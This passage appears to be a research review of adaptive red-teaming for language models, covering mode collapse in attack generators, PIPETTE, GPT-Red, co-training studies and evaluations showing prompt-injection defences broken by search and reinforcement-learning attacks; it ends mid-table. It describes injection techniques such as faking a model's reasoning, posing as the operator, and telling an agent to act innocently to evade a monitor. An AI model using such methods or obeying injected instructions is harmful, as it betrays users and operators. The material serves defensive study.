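Here $r_i$ is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attacks work, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 work or all fail, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group.

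The formula does not reward variety. Suppose a generator uses two strategies equally often, and one works 60 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. The average reward is 0.45, so attacks that use the weaker strategy have a negative advantage on average. Training makes them rarer, even though they work almost a third of the time. As they disappear, the average rises towards 0.6 and the weaker strategy's advantage falls further. This tendency to settle on a few successful strategies is called mode collapse. An attacker loses little by dropping the weaker strategy, but a developer needs examples of both to train on.

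Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the effect in three training runs. After each update, the generator wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava calculated how far apart in meaning the eight were. After 24 updates, this spread had fallen to between 61 and 63 per cent of its original value, while the share of requests on which the first attack worked had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen the red team improve steadily. In two of the runs the spread also rose sharply at first, so a developer might miss the problem in a short run.

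In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tested whether the generator's attacks narrow because the defending model, trained alongside it, learns to block some strategies and leaves fewer to use. The attacks narrowed sooner when Tava kept the defender fixed. After 12 updates, their spread was 50 per cent of its original value, compared with 89 per cent when the defender kept learning. Attacks that resembled an earlier success were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to work than those that resembled an earlier failure, so rewarding success alone kept pushing the generator towards what had already worked. Tava ran each version only once, so the exact figures could easily change in a repeat, but the direction matches the formula's prediction.

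### A larger collection and a weaker agent

In the PIPETTE study, He and colleagues tested whether the generator that finds more attacks also gives a better defence. They used two published generators of prompt injections, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to attack two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 560 practice pairs, each combining a user task with a malicious task. They retrained the models separately on all the successful injections from each generator, then used the three held-out attacks described earlier to test them on 40 task pairs from a different benchmark.

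Training Qwen3-4B on PISmith's attacks protected it less than training it on RL-Hammer's, although PISmith had been more successful at attacking the original model. PISmith hijacked the agent on 68.75 per cent of the practice pairs and collected 7,132 successful injections, compared with 33.39 per cent and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. The team then used reinforcement learning to retrain Qwen3-4B separately on each collection. The most effective of the three held-out attacks hijacked the agent trained on PISmith's attacks on 47.5 per cent of the test pairs, compared with 27.5 per cent for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's.

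The table gives this worst-case success rate for all four combinations of agent and training method. "Recorded actions" means the agent learned to copy what it had done on the same task without an injection.

| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| Qwen3-4B, recorded actions | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |
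| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recorded actions | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 20.0% (8 of 40) |

Training on PISmith's collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four settings, but in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks. In the fourth, it produced the stronger agent by one task. The two generators also found nearly the same number of attacks on Llama (1,783 and 1,671), so the Llama results provide little evidence about the effect of a larger collection. The case for a real difference therefore depends mostly on the one setting with a larger gap, 19 tasks against 11.

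With only 40 tasks, that gap is quite uncertain. If the two results came from separate samples of tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 20-point difference would run from about −1 to +39 points. Two equally vulnerable agents would differ by at least 20 points about 11 per cent of the time.

Both agents faced the same 40 tasks, however, so how easily chance could produce the gap depends on how many of those tasks ended with both agents hijacked, which He and colleagues don't report. If the 11 tasks on which one agent was hijacked were all among the other's 19, the agents differed on eight tasks, always in the same direction, and chance would produce such a one-sided split less than 1 per cent of the time. If there was no overlap, they differed on 30 tasks, split 19 to 11, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 20 per cent of the time. These calculations also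 ignore variation between training runs, since the same agent retrained on the same attacks could get a somewhat different score.

The experiment therefore doesn't establish that PISmith's attacks produced a worse defence, but it is stronger evidence against the assumption that they produced a better one. Although PISmith had hijacked twice as many practice tasks, the interval nearly rules out the possibility that the agent trained on its attacks was much safer.

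### Rewarding new strategies

He and colleagues suspect that both generators kept reusing a few strategies. Both already encouraged variety, but in the text of an attack and not in how it worked. RL-Hammer could earn a reward for making its attacks differ from one another, and its developers reported that it did so by changing letter case and wording or by adding irrelevant text at the start. PISmith encouraged less predictable word choices, but did so less once attacks began to succeed.

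PIPETTE's generator instead earns an extra reward for using a new strategy. To recognise new strategies, the software builds a dictionary of those found so far. A small language model reads each successful injection and describes how it works in general terms, without account numbers or other task details. One strategy is to pretend that the user's task is already finished and then set a new one. Another is to present the malicious task as an item in a workflow record, so that it looks like part of the job.

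A second model turns each description into a list of numbers. The software then looks for 32 basic strategies from which it can approximately rebuild all the descriptions, by solving

$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|X - D\Gamma\|_F^2 + \alpha\,\|\Gamma\|_{1,1}$$

The columns of $X$ are the descriptions, the columns of $D$ are the basic strategies, and $\Gamma$ records how much of each strategy goes into each description. The first term penalizes rebuilt descriptions that are far from the originals, and the second penalizes drawing heavily on many strategies, so the solution tends to rebuild each description from just a few. A language model then names and defines each basic strategy, and the software merges near-duplicates.

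To score a new injection, the software picks out the five basic strategies that contribute most to its description. A language model grades from 1 to 5 how fully they explain the way the injection works, and the software rescales the grade to an explainability score, $\text{ES}$, between 0 and 1. The extra reward is

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \Phi_{\text{attack}} \cdot (1 - \text{ES})$$

where $\Phi_{\text{attack}}$ is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it didn't. A successful injection that the dictionary explains almost completely, with a score of 0.9, earns 0.1. One with a score of 0.25 earns 0.75. A failed injection earns nothing, however original it is, so the generator can't collect the reward by writing nonsense.

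Every 25 training steps, the software rebuilds the dictionary, keeping the earlier strategies and adding the injections that the old dictionary explained poorly. The generator therefore soon stops getting much of the extra reward for a new strategy, and it gains little by returning to an old one.

He and colleagues used the same score to test for mode collapse. At regular intervals they built a dictionary from everything a generator had found so far and measured how well that dictionary explained the static held-out attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off early, at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stagnated or declined. PIPETTE's rose to about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. PIPETTE's generator had trained to satisfy the grader, which He and colleagues have not checked against human judgement, so the size of this gap is less certain than its direction.

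Agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks had the lowest worst-case rate in all four settings. With reinforcement learning, the held-out attacks hijacked Qwen3-4B on 8 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the better of the other two collections, and Llama on 4, compared with 10. With recorded actions, they hijacked Qwen3-4B on 1 task, compared with 5, and Llama on 2, compared with 6. Because PIPETTE's lead held in every setting, it is stronger evidence than the comparison between RL-Hammer and PISmith.

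The experiment still does not isolate the effect of variety, because PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and sampled the practice tasks differently. A cleaner experiment would train every agent on the same number of attacks and vary only the number of strategies. Variety also doesn't always help much. In Kang and colleagues' image experiments, adding a second type of change to the training barely improved the score against held-out attacks.

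Other researchers have also rewarded variety directly, with mixed results. *CoFiBreak* (2026) describes a generator of multi-turn jailbreaks that found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the best earlier method. But it recognises strategies from a fixed list, so it can't reward any that aren't on it. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a variety reward sometimes produced a generator whose attacks were more diverse and succeeded more often on unfamiliar goals. The reward also made training unstable, and some runs ended with a very poor generator.

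### What the hardened agents withstood

The second half of PIPETTE trains the agent. Before each action, the agent must check whether the data it just read contains instructions and whether its planned action serves the user's task. It earns a reward for making these checks and for finishing the task safely.

A further reward applies to each word or word fragment, $y$, that the agent writes. The developer knows where the injection is during training, so the software can ask how likely the agent would have been to write $y$ under two different instructions:

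$$r_{\text{tok}}(y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{P(y \mid \text{told to obey the injection})}$$

Words consistent with ignoring the injection get a positive reward, and words consistent with obeying it get a negative one. The agent can therefore learn which part of a long series of actions went wrong, which it couldn't learn from a single score at the end.

On AgentDojo, the test benchmark, five types of static attack succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average against either small model. Training didn't make the agents overcautious. Qwen3-4B completed 65 per cent of harmless tasks after training and 62 per cent before, a difference of three tasks out of 97.

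Adaptive attacks did better. The table shows the share of the 40 test pairs on which the stronger of two automated searches succeeded, with up to 248 attempts per pair.

| Agent | Before extra training | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | none tested | 10.0% |

The 10 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, is the share of pairs on which the search eventually hijacked the agent (4 of 40). Every attempt failed on the other 36 pairs, so fewer than one attempt in 2,000 succeeded overall. A patient attacker would care more about the rate per task. If such a search has a 10 per cent chance of hijacking the agent on each task, someone who targets ten unrelated tasks has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding on at least one. With only 40 pairs, the true rate for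 tasks like these could plausibly be from 3 to 24 per cent.

The rate for ordinary tasks may be lower, because He and colleagues chose the 40 pairs from those on which static attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B. On the other hand, the model writing the attacks had only 4 billion parameters, and its instructions contained nothing about how PIPETTE works. A stronger attacker who designed attacks around the agent's two checks might well succeed more often.

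### Whether new attacks recombine old ones

PIPETTE's dictionary method comes from *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas and colleagues, 2026). Dabas and colleagues analysed 32 papers on attacks to examine their hypothesis that new jailbreaks largely recombine older techniques. He and colleagues cite this work as evidence that resistance to unseen attacks depends on the variety of the training attacks and not only on their number.

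If the hypothesis is right, defenders have a much more manageable job. A set of 32 techniques allows 496 pairs and 4,960 combinations of three, before counting variations in wording. A developer could hardly train on every combination, but could train on all 32 techniques and hope that the protection extends to combinations of them.

PIPETTE relies on protection against individual techniques extending to their combinations. Its generator earns an extra reward for attacks with new parts, but almost none for a new combination of familiar parts, because the dictionary already contains those parts. If an agent resists two techniques separately but fails when an injection uses both, the generator earns the ordinary reward for finding that injection, but no more than for repeating a known attack. Whether protection does extend to combinations is the central question for this approach, and the PIPETTE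 experiments don't test it separately.

It is also unclear which attacks would count as outside the dictionary. In PIPETTE, the grader splits a technique into components, gives critical ones twice the weight of the others, and calculates the share of the total weight that the dictionary covers. Suppose an injection has two critical components and one minor one, and the dictionary lacks one of the critical components. The dictionary covers three-fifths of the weight, which earns a grade of 2. The grader then deducts a point for the missing critical component, which leaves the lowest grade, so the injection counts as entirely new.

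The result depends heavily on how general the descriptions are. Nearly every injection gives the agent a false reason to trust some text, so a dictionary with an entry that broad would explain almost every attack, and no attack could count against the hypothesis. If the entries were as specific as exact wordings, every attack would count as new. A fair test would fix the dictionary and its level of detail before new attacks appear, then check whether models trained on the dictionary resist the attacks it explains well.

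An attack can fit a familiar description even when earlier training did little to stop it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an injection that imitates the target model's private reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's instructions as its own earlier reasoning. One could call this an old technique, since attackers have long made their text look as if it came from a trusted source. Yet GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had trained to put instructions from trusted sources first, resisted only 5.2 per cent of a set of these attacks.

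Any dictionary of this kind probably leaves out some attacks. GCG's machine-optimised strings and the random alterations in best-of-N have no technique that a reader could easily describe. A dictionary of strategies found in text may also have no entry for an attack that depends on the layout of an image.

### GPT-Red and its many defenders

OpenAI found the fake-reasoning attack with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models and described in July 2026. GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which attacker and defenders train against each other. In each round, the software chooses a task, one of the defenders, a goal for the attacker, and a place to insert the attack, such as a single email or search result. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it based on the defender's response, and submits one final version.

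The attacker earns a reward if the final version of its attack achieves its goal within the rules. An attack that changes something a real attacker couldn't reach earns nothing. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task. Both models then learn from the result. The whole process used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models.

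Self-play pushes the attacker to keep changing its attacks, because an attack stops earning rewards once the defender has learned to resist it. In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate dip when the defender learned to resist a strategy and recover when the attacker found another. Defenders trained this way also became more robust than those trained against fixed attackers. When only the attacker learned, it did well mainly against the defender it had trained against and was more prone to mode collapse. This agrees with Tava's finding that attacks narrow sooner against a fixed defender.

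In early runs, an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of strategies, even though the defender was also learning. OpenAI therefore trained the attacker against many defenders, including models that were highly robust to different types of attack. No single trick beats them all, so the attacker has to probe each one for its particular weakness. In one experiment with nine fixed defenders, attacks that beat one model often failed against the others.

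That result shows that the attacker had learned more than one strategy, but not how many it could use against any one model. An attacker with one effective strategy for each of nine defenders would produce a similar pattern. Wallace and colleagues base their wider claim that GPT-Red's attacks are diverse on reading examples, and they give no count of strategies.

GPT-Red also did well on systems it hadn't trained against. It found working attacks in more scenarios of a 2025 prompt-injection competition than the human competitors had. After practising in a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

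### What still got through GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and Wallace and colleagues tested the result. They ranked attacks by how often they worked, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some tasks out of training: one set from each area of use, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half the attacks in each test, and 89 per cent in the best. The model may therefore have failed against nearly half the attacks in its worst test, although errors in the labels and scoring account for some of the failures.

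Other tests gave much better results. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios, without the safeguards that OpenAI's products add, fewer than 4 per cent of attempts worked. The human competitors' original attacks all failed. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9 per cent of the fake-reasoning attacks that had nearly always worked against GPT-5.1.

These results show a large improvement, but most of the attacks came from GPT-Red or its predecessors, which also supplied the training attacks. Few attacks succeeded partly because GPT-5.6 had learned to resist this family of attackers, which can make its protection look wider than it is. In the Go experiments, KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it trained against but still lost most of its games to a new one.

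The human attacks are a more independent test, but an easier one, because the competitors wrote them for earlier models and couldn't revise them when they failed against GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. They also report that GPT-Red was trained less on images, on attacks spread over several conversation turns, and on jailbreaks.

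We also can't tell from OpenAI's results how much of the improvement came from variety. GPT-Red had more computation, more kinds of tasks and more defenders than its predecessors. OpenAI didn't train a comparison version of GPT-5.6 on equally strong but less varied attacks.

### Co-training with a single defender

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) also trained an attacker and a defender together, and found that the attacks became less varied. They updated the two in turn, ten steps at a time. They started with an attacker that had already trained on its own. Otherwise the defender quickly dominated, because blocking weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones.

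The resulting defender, based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, was much safer than the original model, but it improved unevenly. The table gives the share of prompts in each of four collections that drew a harmful response.

| Collection of prompts | Before training | Trained with a 7-billion-parameter attacker | Trained with a 14-billion-parameter attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
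| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |

DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a collection of jailbreaks that people wrote and shared online. Training reduced their success rate by only about two-fifths, and using the larger attacker hardly helped, though it clearly improved the results on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the narrow range of training attacks may explain this weakness, but they didn't test that directly. AdvGame, an earlier co-training method, reduced DAN's success rate to 10.3 per cent with the same defender and a 7-billion-parameter attacker. It used a different learning algorithm, however, so the comparison can't show whether the variety of training attacks made the difference.

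To see how narrow the attacks were, the Microsoft team read samples from an attacker trained against a fixed GPT-4.1. It nearly always presented the harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. The team then tried two methods of making its word choices less predictable. One added new settings, such as a documentary or a training course, but the attacker still hid each request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario, and its success rate fell from 83.9 to 73.4 per cent. A stronger version of this method made the output incoherent. The other method left both the success rate and the variety almost unchanged. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward has to measure strategy, which PIPETTE's dictionary is meant to do.

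Like OpenAI, Bullwinkel and colleagues saw attackers collapse when they trained with one defender. They suggest using a varied pool of defenders, which is the remedy OpenAI adopted.

In contrast, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *TriPlay-RL* that their attacker stayed highly diverse during co-training. They penalised attacks that resembled earlier successes, rewarded attacks that worked on several models, and trained the judge. Over 16 rounds, the largest attacker's success rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 22 to 68 per cent. Over ten rounds of defender training, the success rate of one standard set of jailbreaks fell from 31.5 to 4.6 per cent.

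The penalties compared wording and overall meaning, much as RL-Hammer's did, so they could have rewarded superficial changes too. But Tan and colleagues also gave the attacker examples of nine ways to disguise a request and told it which one to use each time. This probably helped to prevent collapse, since the attacker couldn't drop a technique that worked less often. However, people supplied the list of techniques, and the attacker had little incentive to find others.

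## Attackers who adapt to a finished defence

When an attacker and a defender train together, each can respond to the other. After release, the model stays the same until its next update, and attackers can study it for as long as they like. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, therefore requires the adaptive attack to come after the defence is complete. The paper compares this final attack to the test data set aside for judging a trained model. If the developer changes the defence, the new version must be tested with a new attack.

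Static attacks can't provide this kind of test. They worked on some earlier model, and the developer has often seen them or others like them. A defence that blocks them gets the same score whether it has removed the underlying weakness or only recognises the wording.

### Thirteen image defences

An adaptive test can still be weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen image-classifier defences recently published at leading conferences. By 2020, the designers of nearly all defences tried adaptive attacks on them, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen, and in most cases reduced accuracy to that of a network without the defence.

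Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those of the defences' designers. One defence added a detector for each class to an ordinary classifier. After the classifier named a class, that class's detector could reject the image. The designers had adversarially trained the detectors, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to hold. But the designers' test attack wasted much of the small change it could make to the image, because it tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors when it only had to fool the one for the class the classifier named. The new attack picked one wrong class, pushed both the classifier and that class's detector towards it, and repeated this for every other wrong class. Accuracy under attack fell from 30 to 11 per cent.

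Training on a weak attack can also make a network less robust. ME-Net, another of the thirteen, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its designers combined this with adversarial training and measured about 50 per cent accuracy under attack. Their attack based each step on a single random deletion, although the network deletes different pixels each time it runs. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 deletions at each step, and accuracy fell to 32 per cent. The same type of network reaches more than 40 per cent with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it less robust, probably because the attack used in training was too weak to find the images most likely to fool the network.

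### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran a similar exercise in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025, presented at USENIX Security 2026) on twelve defences for language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They considered testing in this field worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier, because designers mostly reused old collections of attacks or ran general-purpose attack programs with little computing power and without adjusting them to the defence.

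All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidates, scores them by how the defended system responds, keeps the most promising and uses them to write the next batch. The four families differ mainly in where the candidates come from:

- gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which word changes would help, but they are unreliable for text, and Nasr and colleagues used them on only one defence;
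- reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks, and in these experiments the model could also read the designers' account of how their defence worked;
- search methods keep a pool of attacks and have a language model rewrite the best ones, with up to 800 attempts at each task;
- people wrote attacks in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Two of the defences add markers or reminders to the prompt. Static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time, but search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Four others filter for injected instructions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, search beat three of them on at least 90 per cent of tasks and the fourth on 71 per cent.

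MELON, another of the twelve defences, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request for a summary in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the data rather than the user. Search beat MELON on 76 per cent of tasks without any information about this mechanism. With that information, the attacking model wrote instructions that told the agent to behave innocently while summarising, and the rate rose to 95 per cent.

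### Defences trained on existing attacks

Three of the twelve defences train the model on attacks that their designers generated with templates and optimisation. All three failed almost completely.

Meta SecAlign is a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B trained further to resist prompt injection. Its designers reported that static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2 per cent of the time, but a search-based attack raised this to 96 per cent. Circuit breakers had done well against GCG and PAIR in Hu and colleagues' comparison, but an attack using reinforcement learning succeeded on 100 per cent of harmful requests. StruQ trains a model to keep the user's instructions separate from the data it reads. Reinforcement learning was used to find text that, when placed in the data, would make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task, and it succeeded in every case tried. Most of the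 successful attacks on these defences imitated messages from the system's operator.

The attacking model also found a flaw in the StruQ experiment's scoring. It could score highly by repeating the target phrase many times, which exploits language models' tendency to repeat text and reveals little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

They attribute the failures to overfitting on a small, fixed set of attacks. The earlier experiments on images and text support this explanation, but these results don't rule out other causes. Defences not trained on attacks failed about as badly, so the results don't show that such training is worse than the alternatives.

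The search results on AgentDojo allow a direct comparison between Meta SecAlign and the model it started from. The table covers models without any additional defence, and its last column leaves out tasks on which the search never succeeded.

| Model | One static attack | Adaptive search | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
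| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The extra training reduced the static attack's success rate by a factor of seven but hardly affected whether a persistent attacker succeeded, though a typical success took about 2.6 times as many attempts. The static test also poorly predicted the differences between models. Meta SecAlign and GPT-5 mini look almost equally safe in the first column, but the search failed on a quarter of the tasks with GPT-5 mini and only 4 per cent with Meta SecAlign.

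### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared the success of human attackers and of search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both had attempted. Search succeeded on 69 per cent of them and people on all 29. The gap overstates the advantage of a single human attacker, because a combination counted as broken if any one of possibly hundreds of participants succeeded, while the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

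Most human attempts failed, but so many people were trying that a low success rate per attempt gave little protection. In the contest's test of Spotlighting, a defence that marks text in the prompt, 0.9 per cent of submissions worked against one setting of GPT-5 mini. The rate without the defence was lower, at 0.2 per cent, though different people may have attempted the two versions.

Hiring expert attackers is expensive but feasible. *Render Before Reading* (2026) studied a defence that shows text to the model as an image. Seven hired experts spent 144 hours on attacks, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 strategies, and 386 worked against at least one model, an average of about $52 and 22 minutes of work per success.

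By late 2026 automated attackers had caught up with people in some tests. Wallace and colleagues reported that GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human competitors. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) notes that attacks from one large public contest succeed less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But these are transferred attacks, which people developed against other models, so the contest has become a static test for new models.

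Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a stronger attack. Sixteen agents work in teams on the same injection, sharing notes and their best attempts, and make up to 320 attempts in total. In each of 100 scenarios, the attack has to make the target call a tool unrelated to the user's request, such as a health tracker when the user wants to book a tutoring session. The table gives the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded.

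| Target model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |

A developer who tested Gemini 4 Argon with only the weaker attacker would have recorded a perfect score. The stronger attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios, and in 34 with about twice as many attempts. The result of an adaptive test therefore depends on the attacker as well as the defence, and it can go out of date when better attacking models appear.

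Attackers can also apply what they learn from one target to the next. In a separate test on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the stronger attacker began with no stored strategies and succeeded in 65 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. When it could save each successful strategy and reuse it in later scenarios, it succeeded in 95.

These figures don't measure rates of real harm, because the planted tasks were harmless and a model might follow a harmless instruction but refuse a dangerous one. Kurakin and colleagues chose such tasks to test resistance to injection separately from knowledge of what is dangerous, and they note that an attacker could combine harmless steps into a harmful task. They also switched off Google's protections around the Gemini models.

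### Searching inside the training loop

Nasr and colleagues make an exception for adversarial training that optimises attacks against the current model inside the training loop. They write that this has given meaningful robustness, but only against the kinds of attack that the search covers. Mądry and colleagues' image classifiers are the standard example. The protection can be narrow. In the Go experiments, KataGo still lost most of its games to a new adversary after nine rounds of such training. The search also has to be strong, since ME-Net failed even though its designers had run their attack inside the loop.

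Data Sentinel, one of the twelve language-model defences, comes close to testing this exception. It prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails, the text probably contains an instruction that distracted it. The designers trained this detector with a min-max objective so that it would catch attackers who adapt. Attacks found by reinforcement learning still evaded the detector in every case, using text that redefined the terms of the user's task without openly replacing the task. The designers' search for attacks during training had apparently missed this kind.

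PIPETTE reports better results. Its agents withstood most adaptive attacks, although all the attacks they trained on came from outside the training loop. The tests put much less pressure on the defence than those of Nasr and colleagues, but they suggest that training on a varied collection of attacks made in advance can protect agents better than the three failed defences imply.

Some designers now test their own defences more severely. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports results for six adaptive attacks and five types of static attack left out of training. However, the adaptive tests cover only 40 cases and use existing attack methods. Tramèr and colleagues had warned against reusing an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

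### Was the attacker too strong?

Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has a large amount of computation. They want to know whether a defence works at all rather than how hard it is to break. A critic could object that few real attackers would use that much computation.

The objection is weak for the search attacks. Across the combinations of model and defence tested on AgentDojo, the median number of attempts before the first success ranged from 13 to 110. In most cases the search made little progress after the first 100 to 200 attempts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another persistent attacker, which tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, with their default safety settings, revealed all the secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also revealed them all.

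The objection is stronger for the reinforcement-learning attacks that beat circuit breakers and StruQ. These attacks used 32 sessions of five attempts for each target, and repeated this process during training. They also relied on the probabilities the model assigned to the attacker's desired text. A company can hide these probabilities from its users, but anyone who downloads an open model can see them.

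The success rates also aren't a reliable way to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test, so the tasks, the models and the definition of success vary, and they chose the attack they thought most likely to work in each case. The difference between 96 per cent for Meta SecAlign and 100 per cent for circuit breakers therefore doesn't show which defence is stronger. The study does show that each designer's own test had greatly overstated the protection.

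The hardest objection to dismiss is that a defence can be useful even if it eventually fails. Nasr and colleagues accept that a system can be secure because breaking it would take too much computation, as with encryption. They argue that a defence doesn't have this kind of security if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. But a day on a cluster costs money, and many attackers would not pay for it. Meta SecAlign's 37 attempts would not deter anyone who can automate them, but 37,000 might deter many people. To judge a defence between these extremes, a developer needs to know how fast the attacker's costs rise.

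### When both sides spend more

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how the compute used for attack and defence affects whether attacks succeed, in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, published at ICML 2025. They tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most were classifiers, which decided, for example, whether an email was spam, so the researchers could count errors without a judge. The main attack, GCG, optimised a ten-token string for each text and appended it.

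Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. But on spam, one Pythia model was easier to attack than another less than a fiftieth of its size.

Adversarial training worked much more consistently. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new examples to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. The attack success rate fell from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent within five rounds on several tasks, and later fell below 5 per cent for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach the same level of robustness. Nasr and colleagues exempt this repeated process from their criticism, and it did protect language models against the attack used in training.

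The protection extended to BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds text at the end. It extended less well when the attacker changed only the position of the GCG string. Larger models kept most of their protection when the string was nine-tenths of the way through the text, and smaller ones kept less. No model was reliably protected when the string was at the beginning.

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues worked out how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2 per cent success rate as the developer trains for longer. The trend is roughly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, which corresponds to

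$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

$A$ is the attacker's computation, $D$ is the computation used for adversarial training, and $c$ and $s$ are constants for a given model. The exponent $s$, which is the slope of the line, was below 1 for every model, so when the developer doubles their computation, the attacker needs less than double to keep up. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, a developer who used 100 times as much computation would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. If both sides double their computation, the attack succeeds more often.

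With the same amount of adversarial training, larger models took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, sufficiently large models could take more compute to attack than to defend. That prediction extrapolates from models of up to about 12 billion parameters and from an attack the models had trained against. Additional adversarial training helped the defender even less when the attack or the threat model was new.

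The slope also doesn't reflect how often each side has to repeat its work. The developer trains the model once, while this attacker optimises a new string for every text. Someone who needs a thousand successes has to run the optimisation a thousand times, unless one string works on many texts.

### Counting computation instead of attempts

Most tests limit the number of attempts, which counts every attempt equally however much computation it takes. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose counting arithmetic operations instead. Running a language model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations. One step of GCG tests 128 candidate strings on the target, so it takes far more computation than putting a request into a ready-made template. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of requests on which an attack succeeds against the average computation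 used, and read off the amount needed to succeed on half of them.

They applied this to Qwen3-4B and a version given extra safety training by reinforcement learning. Each attack had up to ten steps per request. The last two columns show how many trillions of operations an attack needed to succeed on half the requests.

| Attack | Success, original | Success, safety-trained | Cost, original | Cost, safety-trained |
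|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
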